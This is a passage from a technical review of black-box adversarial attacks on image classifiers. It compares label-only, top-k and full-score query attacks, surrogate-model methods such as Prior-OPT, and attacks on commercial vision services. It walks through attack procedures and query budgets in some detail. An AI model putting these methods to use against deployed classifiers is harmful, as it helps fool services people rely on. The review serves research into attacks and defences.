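Part of the difference comes from image size. The original test used images with 150,528 values, and the newer one used images with 268,203. If every value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance is 1.33 times as large for the larger image, which turns 10.95 into 14.6. The rest could come from the model, the starting images, or the use of a mean in one paper and a median in the other. A few images on which the attack makes little progress can raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

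The choice of target also affects how hard the attack is. Xu and colleagues always use the next class in ImageNet's numbered list. Related classes are often adjacent in that list, so the attack may only have to change the label from one terrier breed to another. GuidedRay's tests use a random target, which is probably harder. The starting image can matter just as much, because the farther it is from the original image, the more distance the attack has to remove.

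The threshold for success also varies between papers. On ImageNet, an attack must stay within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 to succeed in DPAttack's tests, but within 0.2 in GuidedRay's. An attack that needs a distance of 0.1 on every image would therefore score 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Results also depend on the norm. HopSkipJump does badly under ℓ∞ but is still a standard baseline under ℓ2.

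Running score-based and label-only attacks under one protocol removes many of these problems. Zheng and colleagues did this in their benchmark, using the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures and the same models for both. When they repeated some of the tests on five random sets of pictures, the ranking of attacks stayed the same. Pictures far from the decision boundary took many queries for both kinds of attack, so part of what makes a picture hard to attack doesn't depend on the feedback the attacker gets.

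However, their main rankings rank the two families separately, and some of their query counts follow different rules. In a plot of queries per picture, they left out pictures for which a label-only attack found no starting point, but recorded zero queries when a score-based attack failed at the same stage. Comparing the two curves directly would therefore be misleading.

A shared protocol must also specify whether and how to test an attack outside the setting it was designed for. RayS was designed for untargeted attacks. Zheng and colleagues adapted it to targeted ones and ranked it first among label-only random searches, but in GuidedRay's tests it never succeeded in a targeted attack on an ImageNet image. The two teams may have adapted it differently, since GuidedRay's version of RayS starts without an image of the target class.

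## Why did a label-only attack beat the attacks built for top-k scores?

The label-only attack probably won because it was designed for the problem that all three attacks had to solve. In a targeted attack without full scores, the attacker starts from a picture that already has the target label and has to bring it close to the clean picture. The two top-k attacks adapt full-score methods to this problem and seem to make poor use of the one score they receive. The result doesn't show that the score is worthless, because an attacker can always ignore it.

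### The survey's experiment

Suya and colleagues tested whether attackers could fill the gaps in their survey by adapting methods from better-studied settings. They chose the top-k setting. The only published attack they had found for it was the partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which they call top-k NES. They adapted Square Attack to top-k scores and added SignFlip, a label-only attack, for comparison.

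All the attacks were targeted and could use up to 100,000 queries. Because k was 1, each response contained one label and one score, and SignFlip used only the label. Suya and colleagues don't name the model they attacked. They appear to have used the survey's standard 100 pictures and ℓ∞ budget of about 0.063, which is slightly larger than the 0.05 used in the original tests of top-k NES.

Their top-k Square Attack borrows its overall plan from top-k NES and its random changes from Square Attack.

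1. Start from a random picture of the target class.
2. Try random changes of the kind Square Attack uses, to lower the loss.
3. Once the loss is below a threshold, try to reduce the distance from the clean picture while keeping the target class in the top k.
4. If ten attempts in a row fail, halve the threshold and continue.

The threshold determines when the attack can move closer to the clean picture. Top-k NES uses a fixed threshold, but fixing it made Square Attack's results even worse. Suya and colleagues therefore started it at 1 and let the attack lower it as needed.

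They don't state which loss they used. If it was the cross-entropy loss from the targeted Square Attack, it equals minus the logarithm of the target's score, and each threshold corresponds to a minimum score:

| Threshold on the loss | Minimum score for the target class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.125 | 0.88 |

Suppose the target class is toaster and the current picture gives it a score of 0.40. The attack tries ten times in a row to shrink the change, but each time the label switches to tabby cat. It then has to raise the toaster score to at least 0.61 before trying again. Shrinking the change usually lowers the toaster score, so starting from a higher score makes the label more likely to stay toaster.

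The top-k Square Attack did much better than top-k NES as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip beat it over most of that range. In a blog post on the survey, two of its authors make the milder claim that the new attack fails to outperform label-only attacks "in some settings".

### How large was SignFlip's lead?

Suya and colleagues plot success rates from 100 to 100,000 queries but give few of them as numbers. In the text, they report a success rate of over 30% for their top-k Square Attack but don't say after how many queries. The best label-only attack, presumably SignFlip, reached 20% after 10,000 queries.

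These figures are hard to reconcile with SignFlip's overall lead unless they refer to different points on the plot. If the 30% is also for 10,000 queries, the top-k Square Attack was ahead there and must have fallen behind elsewhere. If it is for 100,000 queries, SignFlip could have been ahead throughout, but top-k NES then did far worse than in its original tests. In those tests, it succeeded on nearly half of all pictures within about 50,000 queries, with a smaller perturbation budget. In the survey, it would still have trailed a rival with a success rate between 30% and 40% after 100,000 queries. A harder target model or a less effective implementation could explain the drop.

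With only 100 pictures, chance could also move a rate of 30% up or down by about nine points. Comparisons between attacks are somewhat more reliable than that if all the attacks were tested on the same pictures, because a picture that is hard for one attack tends to be hard for the others. The experiment is good evidence that the top-k attacks had no clear advantage over SignFlip, but weak evidence of how far behind they were.

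### An attacker can always ignore the scores

Any label-only attack is also a top-k attack, since it runs exactly as before if the attacker discards the scores. In the same way, an attacker with full scores can discard all but the top k. For a given model, set of pictures and pair of budgets, the best possible success rates must therefore satisfy

best label-only attack ≤ best top-k attack ≤ best full-score attack

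SignFlip's win is consistent with this. It means that, over most of the range, the best of the three available top-k attacks was SignFlip.

The argument assumes that a provider neither charges more for queries that return scores nor limits them more strictly. Otherwise, an attacker might do better with labels alone.

An attacker who doesn't know which method will work better on a picture can also split the queries. With 100,000 queries, the attacker could run SignFlip for the first 50,000 and the top-k Square Attack for the rest. This succeeds on every picture that either attack would have solved within 50,000 queries. If the two attacks fail on different pictures, the combination could succeed on more pictures than either attack alone.

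However, the inequality doesn't establish how much better the best top-k attack is, and the two sides could be equal. If a classifier returns 1.00 for "toaster" almost everywhere in that class's region, an attacker learns hardly anything more from the score than from the label.

Suya and colleagues think top-k scores should raise success rates significantly, citing the gap between the label-only attack's 20% and the near-perfect results of full-score attacks. But a targeted full-score attack can start at the clean picture and raise the target's score from there, while a top-k attacker can't see that score. Much of the gap may come from this difference, so it doesn't show how much the visible scores help.

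Untargeted attacks, where the useful scores stay visible, provide better evidence. On Google Cloud Vision, SimBA succeeded nearly three times as often as a label-only attack. Neither attack is the best of its kind today, but the result shows that a simple attack can benefit from a short list of scores on a real service.

### Why might the top-k attacks have done badly?

Suya and colleagues suspect that the top-k setting suffers from a technical gap as well as a lack of attention. In their view, an attack that needs more information than the attacker has can be difficult to adapt, and the loss in performance is unpredictable. An attack that needs less works immediately, but it is unclear how much the extra information could improve it. They propose adding the visible score to a label-only attack, or borrowing techniques from attacks on classifiers that give each picture several labels. Their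 preliminary experiments suggest that neither is straightforward.

The paper doesn't explain in detail why its own attack lost. The designs of the three attacks suggest several possible reasons, though no one appears to have tested these explanations.

Top-k NES uses most of its queries to estimate gradients. The published version would need nearly 22,000 queries to go from a distance of 0.5 to 0.063, even if every reduction worked the first time. SignFlip tries to shrink the change on every other query, initially by about 0.004. At that rate, 110 successful attempts would cover the same distance. In practice, SignFlip slows down as it gets closer to the clean picture, and the released code for top-k NES has some shortcuts, but SignFlip clearly has a large early advantage.

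The ℓ∞ norm probably also favoured SignFlip. Suya and colleagues note in their review of published methods that attacks without gradient estimates tend to do better when the budget is fixed, especially under ℓ∞. This could explain why both random searches beat top-k NES, but not why SignFlip beat the top-k Square Attack, since neither of those two estimates gradients.

Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the loss, while SignFlip keeps any change that preserves the target label. Suppose toaster, the target label, scores 0.62 and flipping a few signs lowers it to 0.60. Square Attack would reject the flip. SignFlip would keep it if toaster is still the top label, and the new picture might be able to move closer to the cat without losing that label. A search that requires a higher score at every step can get stuck at a picture that no single change improves, even if many other pictures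 at the same distance from the cat would also keep the label.

The attacker needs a picture that keeps the target label when the perturbation shrinks, and the picture with the highest score may not be the best one for this. A picture that scores 0.9 for "toaster" might depend on a few large changes that the next reduction will clip, while a picture that scores 0.6 might lose very little. Raising the score helps only to the extent that it predicts which pictures will keep the label, so the top-k Square Attack may use many queries to raise the score further than necessary.

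Square-shaped changes may also work poorly from this starting point. They work well in the ordinary Square Attack because the attacker starts from the clean picture and looks for a pattern that disrupts the classifier. Here the attacker starts from a photograph of a toaster and must keep whatever makes the classifier recognise it. At a distance of 0.5, a single-colour square covering 5% of the picture could wipe out an important part of the toaster. SignFlip initially flips only about 0.1% of the values at a time, scattered across the picture.

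Finally, k = 1 is the least informative top-k setting. Once "toaster" loses first place, the attacker can't see its score and knows no more about it than a label-only attacker does. With k = 10, the attacker could see whether "toaster" had slipped to second place with 0.45 or to eighth with 0.01, and a good attack could respond differently in each case. The result for k = 1 therefore doesn't rule out a larger benefit from scores on services such as Google Cloud Vision or Clarifai, which return ten or twenty labels by default.

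Another possible explanation is that the top-k Square Attack needed more tuning. It was a first attempt by researchers who were mainly working on a survey, while SignFlip's designers had adjusted their step sizes and tested each part of their attack.

### Using scores at the decision boundary

Instead of replacing the label-only search, an attacker can keep it and use the scores to make each step more accurate. The attack in *GSBA^K* works this way, although it assumes full scores, and the K in its name refers to the attacker's goal. It takes the geometry of its search from a label-only attack and consists of three parts:

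1. Use gradient estimates to find a first point on the decision boundary.
2. Add random noise patterns to the picture at that point, and weight each pattern by the scores the model returns, to estimate which way the boundary faces.
3. Use this direction to find a boundary point closer to the clean picture, then return to the second part.

In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 40,000 queries, the new attack succeeded on 69.9% of pictures within an ℓ2 distance of 2, compared with 29.6% for Square Attack. This limit is strict, since on a 224-by-224-pixel picture with values between 0 and 1 it allows a typical change of about 0.005 per value, just over one brightness level out of 255. But the comparison may overstate the new attack's advantage, because Square Attack does better under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2.

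A more relevant test compared two ways of weighting the noise patterns, both starting from the same boundary point. Weighting them by their scores worked better than using the labels alone, which suggests that scores are useful even when the attacker is searching along the boundary, where label-only attacks are strongest.

Scores would probably help only modestly with a single gradient estimate. Based on the earlier comparison of signs with exact slopes, they could reduce the queries needed for an estimate of the same quality by up to about 36%. They would also speed up the search for the boundary. With margins of +0.06 at one point and −0.04 at another, an attacker can guess that the boundary lies about 60% of the way from the first to the second and test there instead of at the midpoint. But in HopSkipJump, even a search that used no queries would save only about a fifth of the queries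 in the first round and less in later ones.

### Would this work with only two scores?

At the edge of its region, the target class is tied for first place with another class. Both are therefore among the top two, so an attacker with k = 2 can calculate the margin between them.

Suppose the attacker has found a point where toaster and tabby cat both score 0.460 and the other classes share the remaining 0.08. Three small nudges give these responses:

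| Two highest scores | Weight from the label | Weight from the margin | Top score minus 0.460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| toaster 0.490, tabby cat 0.430 | +1 | +0.06 | 0.030 |
| toaster 0.465, tabby cat 0.455 | +1 | +0.01 | 0.005 |
| tabby cat 0.480, toaster 0.440 | −1 | −0.04 | 0.020 |

An attacker who sees only the label gives all three nudges the same weight, apart from the sign. The margin shows that the first nudge was six times as effective as the second, so the attacker can give it more weight when choosing a direction.

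The last column shows that even one score could be enough. If the other classes still share 0.08 after each nudge, one of the two leading classes loses whatever the other gains, so the top score rises by half the size of the margin. The label gives the margin's sign. On a real classifier, the other classes' share would change a little, which would add noise to the weights. The attackers in the survey's experiment, who saw only the top score, could in principle have used this method.

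Searching for a closer boundary point doesn't depend on hidden scores either, because the label alone shows which side of the boundary a picture is on.

The opening phase fails because it needs the target class's score before that class is anywhere near the top, and a top-k attacker doesn't have that score. The obvious replacement is the usual opening for label-only attacks, which uses binary search to find the boundary between a picture of the target class and the clean picture. This would probably give a worse starting point, and the starting point matters a lot in targeted attacks. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet nearly doubled when the attacker had 30 pictures of the target class to choose from instead of one. So we can't use the 69.9% for full scores to estimate how well a top-2 version would do.

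Attacking services whose scores don't compete with one another would require a further change. *LFAA* (2023) reports that Google Cloud Vision showed at most ten labels and left out any that scored below 50%. This is consistent with the picture of skiers that Google's service mistook for a dog, where the lowest listed score was also 50%. On such a service, a label can disappear without any other label overtaking it. An attacker trying to keep "dog" on the list can see its score while it is above 50%, but learns only that it is missing once it falls below. Near that limit, the attacker could weight helpful changes to the image by how much they raise the score, but would know only that harmful ones removed the label.

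### Has anyone built a better top-k attack since 2023?

No attack built for top-k scores seems to have appeared since the survey, nor have researchers widely adopted top-k scores as a separate category. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, still divides feedback into a vector of scores and a single predicted label.

One recent full-score attack would need little adaptation, although it is untargeted. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, start with an ordinary untargeted attack. After a few steps, they pick the wrong class with the highest score, and the attack tries to raise that class's score from then on. They reason that an attack that only lowers the true class's score tends to drift, pushing the picture toward one wrong class and then another.

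With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 10,000 iterations, the switch raised SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%. The choice of class mattered, since aiming for a random wrong class cut the rate to 14%. But the attacker doesn't need to search for a good class, because choosing the runner-up on the clean image worked almost as well as waiting a few steps to choose.

An attacker can see the runner-up and its score whenever k is at least 2. The chosen class could later fall to third place, so a slightly larger k would be safer, but the attacker doesn't need 1,000 scores for this.

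The same experiments also show roughly how much the second score helps an untargeted attack. Tariolle and Yger ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 with two losses, allowing 15,000 iterations.

| Loss | Smallest k that allows it | Success rate | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class's score | 1 | 85.0% | 2,601 |
| Margin | 2 | 98.7% | 1,453 |

Adding a second score reduced the failure rate from 15% to just over 1%. But top-k NES seems to have gained little from nine additional scores, so the value of a larger k depends heavily on the attack.

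On two ImageNet models trained to resist adversarial examples, switching to a chosen class made no significant difference. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or was still failing at the limit, so a better strategy could have helped on only a few.

Other researchers have continued to use label-only attacks even on services that return scores. *PuriDefense* (2024) describes a test of the Boundary Attack on Google's label detection with a picture of a dog. The service returned more than five labels with their scores, but the attack used only whether "dog" was among the top five. Within 2,500 queries, it produced a picture that looked almost the same as the original but no longer had "dog" among its top five labels. The test used only one picture and did not compare the result with a score-based attack.

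*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested its label-only DPAttack on image-labelling services from Google, Imagga, Tencent and Baidu. DPAttack needed about 10 to 20 queries, compared with tens or hundreds for ADBA. When a label-only attack needs so few queries, using scores can save few more, which may be one reason researchers see little need for an untargeted top-k attack.

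Targeted attacks leave more room for improvement, but label-only attacks have improved here too. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) argues that existing methods rely on the geometry of the decision boundary and neglect the content of the two images. Its attack uses the edges in the images to guide its changes. GuidedRay, from 2026, looks for better starting directions. Neither idea needs a score, so a top-k attacker could adopt both and then use the visible scores to refine the search. A new top-k attack would have to beat both of these methods and SignFlip to show that using the scores was worthwhile.

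## Can surrogate models make up for the missing scores?

A surrogate can replace much of the missing information, at least in untargeted attacks. It runs on the attacker's machine, so the attacker can compute its scores and gradients exactly without querying the target. Those gradients are more useful the more closely the surrogate resembles the target, and in most published tests the two models were trained on the same images.

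An attacker can make an adversarial example on the surrogate and send it to the target, start a query attack from such an example, or use the surrogate's gradients to choose directions during a query attack.

### Sending examples made on the surrogate

How much feedback the target returns hardly matters if the attacker builds the adversarial example on surrogate models and only then sends it to the target. This approach can work well even in targeted attacks. One of the transfer attacks that Suya and colleagues ran against DenseNet-201, a convolutional network, succeeded on about 85% of images. The survey's best label-only query attack succeeded on 20%, though perhaps against a different model.

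The main difficulty is knowing when to stop optimizing an example on the surrogates. The examples fooled the surrogates almost at once, long before most of them fooled the target. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran beyond the usual 40 steps. But against a model trained to resist adversarial examples, success peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept changing until the end. An attacker who can query the target can test the example as it develops, even if the target returns only a label.

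### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one on the target's answers. Papernot and colleagues described an early form of this attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). It needs only labels:

1. Collect a small set of pictures of the kind the target classifies, and query the target for their labels.
2. Choose an architecture and train a surrogate on the labelled pictures.
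3. Copy each picture, and move the copy a small step in a direction to which the surrogate's output is sensitive.
4. Query the target for the labels of the new pictures, add them to the set, train a new surrogate, and repeat from step 3.

The surrogate learns more about the target's decision boundaries from the new pictures than it would from additional ordinary photographs. However, the set doubles every round, so n starting pictures and ρ rounds take n · 2^ρ queries, or 6,400 for 100 pictures and six rounds. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), stops the doubling after σ rounds and then adds only κ randomly selected pictures per round, which takes n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With σ = 3 and κ = 400, the same example takes 2,000 queries.

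The attacker trains the surrogate once and can then use it to attack any number of pictures. The surrogate only needs to share the target's weak points, so it doesn't have to be as faithful as it would if the goal were to copy the model. But Suya and colleagues report that surrogates trained this way fail on complex image classification tasks.

A newer attack, *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026), avoids part of this problem by training a surrogate for one picture at a time. It selects the roughly 300 pictures closest to the clean one from a random pool of 10,000 and trains a small network on the target's answers for them. It then uses this network's gradients to make adversarial pictures and sends them to the target. If none works, it adds them to the training set, narrows the search to a smaller region, and trains again.

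They ran the attack both with labels and with full scores, so their results show what the scores were worth to this attack. These are the average ℓ∞ distances on ImageNet, after about 490 queries per picture:

| Target | Label only | Full scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.153 | 0.122 |
| ViT-B | 0.165 | 0.144 |

Full scores brought the examples 20% closer on ResNet-50 and 13% closer on ViT-B. Part of this could come from the loss function, which also differed between the two versions. The attack fooled the target on all 100 pictures in every case, but the perturbations were about three times the usual budget of 0.05, so this success rate isn't comparable with those in most other tests. HopSkipJump's average distance on ResNet-50 was 0.361 after 500 queries with labels only.

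Chistyakova and Pautov also prove that their attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. The proof makes the strong assumption that the attacker can fool the new surrogate in every round, however small the search region has become.

### Starting a query attack from surrogate examples

When an example fails to transfer, the attacker can use it as the starting point for a query attack. Suya and colleagues tried this with full scores and an ensemble of four surrogates. Their Hybrid-Square attack first sends examples made on the surrogates, then runs Square Attack on the ones that fail. They compared it with ordinary Square Attack and with ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate gradients as the directions for a gradient estimate.

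| Attack | What the surrogates supply | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | nothing | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | starting pictures | 100% | 117 |

The average of 117 queries is probably low in large part because some pictures needed no search. If 95% of the pictures transferred on the first query and the other 5% took Square Attack's usual 2,317 queries, the average would also be 117. So the average doesn't show that the better starting point sped up the search on difficult pictures.

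An untargeted label-only attack can also use a failed example as its starting direction. The first misclassified image in that direction is outside the perturbation budget, but often by much less than one found in a random direction.

### Putting surrogate gradients into a ray search

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prior-OPT, which adds surrogate gradients to Sign-OPT. The paper calls these gradients priors because the attacker has them before querying the target.

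Sign-OPT looks for the direction θ in which the distance D(θ) to the decision boundary is shortest. The surrogate has a boundary of its own, at a distance the attacker can find by binary search without querying the target. The attacker wants the gradient of this distance, but can't differentiate through a binary search. Ma and colleagues therefore use the surrogate's margin, which is zero at its boundary:

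gradient of the distance = −(gradient of the margin with respect to θ) / (slope of the margin along the ray)

In the earlier two-pixel example, the target's label changed where x + 2y reached 2. Suppose the surrogate's margin is 2 − x − y, so its boundary is a different line that also passes through (2, 0). The attacker is searching along (1, 0). Turning slightly to (1, 0.1) while keeping the distance at 2 leads to (1.990, 0.199), where the surrogate's margin is −0.189. This point is past the surrogate's boundary, so the boundary is closer in the new direction. The target's boundary is also closer in that direction, but Sign-OPT would have needed a query to discover this. On a real picture, one gradient computation gives the surrogate's best turn across all 268,203 pixel values.

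Prior-OPT combines these gradients with random directions as follows.

1. Compute one gradient per surrogate, and add random directions until there are 200 directions in total. Adjust them so that they are all perpendicular.
2. Test each random direction with one query, as Sign-OPT does, and add up the results to get one combined direction.
3. Use binary searches on the target to measure how quickly the distance changes along each surrogate gradient and along the combined direction.
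4. Multiply each of these directions by its measured slope and add them up.

The third step guards against a poor surrogate. If the surrogate's gradient is useless, the measured slope is close to zero and the gradient gets almost no weight. If the gradient points the wrong way, the slope has the opposite sign, which reverses the gradient's direction. With one surrogate and 25 queries per search, an estimate takes 249 queries instead of 200.

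Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that uses fewer queries, tests each surrogate gradient with one query and gives all 200 directions equal weight. This equal weighting makes little use of a good surrogate. Even if one surrogate gradient matched the true gradient exactly and the other 199 directions were random, the resulting estimate would have a cosine of only 0.07 with the true gradient.

PARS-OPT, from Xu and colleagues, combines Prior-OPT's estimate with the momentum of ARS-OPT.

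### How good does the surrogate have to be?

Let α be the cosine between a surrogate's gradient and the true one. For one surrogate, q directions and d pixel values, Ma and colleagues prove that Prior-OPT's estimate has

expected squared cosine = α² + (1 − α²) · ((2/π)(q − 2) + 1) / (d − 1)

The second term is nearly the same as Sign-OPT's expected squared cosine, which is about 0.00048 for a 299 × 299 picture and 200 directions. Even if the surrogate's gradient is 84 degrees away from the true one (α = 0.1), α² is 0.01, which raises the expected squared cosine to about 0.0105, or 22 times Sign-OPT's. An attacker using only random directions would need about 4,400 sign tests to match it.

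The surrogate is so valuable because random directions align so poorly with the true gradient. In 268,203 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the true gradient, so a surrogate only needs a cosine of about that size to be worth including. The practical threshold is somewhat higher because this calculation leaves out the extra binary searches. Each further surrogate adds its own α², after the attacker removes whatever its gradient has in common with the others.

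### Untargeted attacks

Xu and colleagues tested PARS-OPT against Inception-v4 with two surrogates, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception. These are the mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | Surrogates | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 8.79 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.60 | 9.30 |
| QEBA | none | 16.54 | 3.66 |
| Prior-OPT | two | 13.42 | 3.12 |
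| PARS-OPT | two | 9.91 | 3.05 |

After 2,000 queries, PARS-OPT's perturbations were about a fifth as large as Sign-OPT's. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the surrogates, because momentum alone made little difference. But QEBA, which uses no surrogate, produced perturbations not much larger than PARS-OPT's, and by 10,000 queries the gap had nearly closed.

The surrogate's architecture matters too. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* warns that surrogate-assisted attacks do much worse when the surrogate and target have different architectures. Xu and colleagues' results for the Swin Transformer support this. With the convolutional ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, PARS-OPT's mean distance after 2,000 queries was 29.26, compared with 41.91 for ARS-OPT. Adding ConViT, another transformer, as a second surrogate reduced PARS-OPT's mean distance to 12.73.

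Starting from a surrogate example helps most when queries are scarce. Ma and colleagues attacked ResNet-101 using the closely related ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Within 1,000 queries, Prior-OPT succeeded on 42.0% of images from a random start and 94.6% from a surrogate example. On Inception-v4, the surrogate start raised the success rate within 1,000 queries from 17.8% to 64.7%, but after 10,000 queries the random start was slightly ahead, at 99.1% against 98.1%.

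The largest gain was on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the internet. It can classify ImageNet pictures by comparing each one with the names of the 1,000 classes. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of pictures, ARS-OPT on 30.7% and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 78.8%.

### Why do surrogates help less in targeted attacks?

In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, surrogates gave the attacker an early advantage that had mostly disappeared by 20,000 queries. PARS-OPT-S searches the same smaller space as ARS-OPT-S.

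| Attack | Surrogates | 2,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT | none | 65.53 | 12.69 |
| PARS-OPT | two | 43.91 | 12.32 |
| ARS-OPT-S | none | 59.15 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT-S | two | 55.28 | 8.33 |

The best result, 7.38, came from an attack without surrogates. Xu and colleagues attribute this result to the attack's momentum, though the smaller space again seems to matter more. With the smaller space, adding surrogates made the final result slightly worse.

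One reason is that the surrogate may not have the target class where the attacker needs it. Suppose the attacker has found a direction in which the target model's label changes from "tabby cat" to "toaster". In the same direction, the surrogate's label might change to "microwave" and never reach "toaster". The surrogate's distance to "toaster" would then be infinite and have no gradient. Ma and colleagues get around this by looking slightly beyond the target model's boundary and using whatever wrong label the surrogate gives there. The gradient then shows how to reach "microwave" sooner, which may not help with "toaster". An untargeted attacker rarely has this problem, because any wrong label will do.

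Surrogate gradients also stop being useful after a while. Ma and colleagues ran targeted attacks on another transformer, GC ViT, using two surrogates and no random directions. With the one-query sign tests, the mean distance fell to 37.79 after 5,000 queries and then stayed there. Sign-OPT, using only random directions, reached 13.19 after 20,000. Two surrogates provide only two directions at any point, and once neither reduces the distance, the attack has nothing else to try. Most of the later progress comes from random directions, and Prior-OPT has fewer queries left to test these because it uses some to measure surrogate gradients. On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with two surrogates ended at 17.98, worse than Sign-OPT's 16.28.

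### What if the training data don't match?

According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), a drawback of training a surrogate is that it requires data that closely resemble the target's. Downloading a surrogate doesn't remove this requirement, because someone still had to train it on suitable images. In the tests on Inception-v4, the target and both surrogates were trained on ImageNet, so all three models had the same 1,000 classes. An attacker facing a private model usually can't get a surrogate that matches its training data and classes this closely.

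CLIP is a partial exception, since it learned from different data by a different method. But Ma and colleagues gave it ImageNet's list of classes and chose 1,000 pictures that CLIP and five possible surrogates all classified correctly. The result shows surrogates can help against a model trained on different data, provided the models broadly agree on what is in the pictures.

The tests on defended models make a similar assumption. When the target had been trained to resist adversarial examples, both teams gave the attacker surrogates with the same kind of training, though a real attacker might not know about the defence.

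Suya and colleagues note that an attack can become much less successful unless the two models' training data overlap heavily. Mismatched labels are a problem even when the pictures are similar. Google Cloud Vision draws on tens of thousands of labels, so an ImageNet surrogate will have no class for many of them. To raise the score for one of those labels, the attacker would first have to find something in the surrogate that corresponds to it.

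### The settings nobody had tried

The table shows where Suya and colleagues found published attacks that query the target. "Partly matching" means the attacker's pictures or labels partly overlap with the target's.

| Attacker's own data | Label only | Top-k scores | Full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| Plenty, but not matching | no | no | no |
| A little, partly matching | no | no | yes |
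| Plenty, partly matching | no | no | no |
| A little, fully matching | yes | no | yes |
| Plenty, fully matching | yes | no | yes |

The top-k column looks a little emptier than it is in practice, because *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* had already tried surrogates on Google Cloud Vision.

In a targeted attack, a surrogate could help a top-k attacker most at the beginning, when the target class's score is hidden. Ilyas and colleagues had to start from a photograph of the target class for this reason. With a surrogate, the attacker could start from the cat photograph and follow the surrogate's gradient until "toaster" appeared on the attacked model's list, after which its real score would be visible. On a service that returns 20 labels, the surrogate would only have to lift "toaster" into the top 20.

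Top-k scores could also reduce the number of queries Prior-OPT needs. An attacker at the boundary who sees the two highest scores could weight each surrogate gradient by the change in margin, which takes one query per direction instead of the roughly 25 needed for a binary search.

No work at any feedback level covers an attacker with plentiful data that only partly match the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case, since anyone can download millions of photographs but few people can obtain a company's private training set. In their example, an attacker with ImageNet wants to fool an unknown medical image classifier. A surrogate trained on ImageNet would have learned about edges and textures but nothing about diseases, and its labels would be no use for choosing a target class. Prior-OPT's measured weights would limit the harm from a bad surrogate, but its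 published tests don't include a mismatch this large.

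## Does withholding or altering scores protect a deployed classifier?

Withholding scores increases the number of queries an attack needs, but the classifier still mislabels the same pictures. The protection is small against untargeted attacks, where good label-only methods need only a few times as many queries, and larger against targeted ones. Returning misleading scores without changing the labels can't protect better than returning no scores, because an attacker can ignore the scores.

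### Attacks on real services

*Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022; presented at a workshop in 2025) argues that published success rates exaggerate the danger to cloud services, whatever those services return. Researchers usually attack a model on their own computer, where it can answer more than 100 queries a second. A cloud service takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per query and charges about $1 per thousand. Attacking 1,000 pictures with 1,000 queries each would cost $1,000, and each picture would take 8 to 33 minutes if the attacker sent one query at a time.

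Local tests can also give the attacker access that a real service would not. The researcher changes the exact numbers that enter the network, whereas a customer uploads a file. That file is often a JPEG, and its compression can erase part of the perturbation. Some attack code, such as that for the Bandits attack, submits impossible images because it doesn't clip pixel values to the valid range.

Resizing also matters, because researchers typically shrink the picture before perturbing it, while a cloud attacker has to perturb the original without knowing what size the network uses. If a service shrinks a picture of 1,200 by 900 pixels to 224 by 224 with plain bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel from four old ones, at most 200,704 of the 1,080,000 original pixels affect the result. Changes to at least 81% of the pixels therefore have no effect.

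To measure these effects, Wu and colleagues built an image-classification service, DeepAPI, which runs standard ImageNet models behind a realistic interface. They attacked 1,000 pictures with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries each. Square Attack succeeded less often through the service than on a local model and needed more queries. Bandits' performance dropped even more, because the gradient is zero at every pixel that the resizing skips. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of pictures both locally and through the service. This is weak evidence about cloud services, since SimBA had needed more than 1,000 queries on average in its original test, and the perturbation budget ruled out its usual step size.

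A service that preprocesses images can hinder attackers who ignore the preprocessing, but attackers can adapt. *RobustBlack* cites 2023 work by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini in which unfamiliar preprocessing made attacks about seven times less effective, but attacks designed around the preprocessing easily overcame this loss.

Tests on commercial services are also less reassuring. After the 2018 demonstration on Google Cloud Vision, *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) introduced four attacks on commercial image detectors that use only the detectors' public interfaces. The attacks divide a picture into meaningful regions to decide where to change it. In *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) used surrogate models to reduce the number of queries needed against commercial services. The most relevant result for a provider considering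 withholding scores comes from DPAttack, a label-only method that needed only about 10 to 20 queries on several commercial services. Those attacks were untargeted, though, which can make them easy on a service that gives each picture several labels.

### Scores that point the wrong way

In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed AAA, a defence that changes the scores after the model has computed them. It keeps the predicted label but makes the margin appear to grow when it is shrinking.

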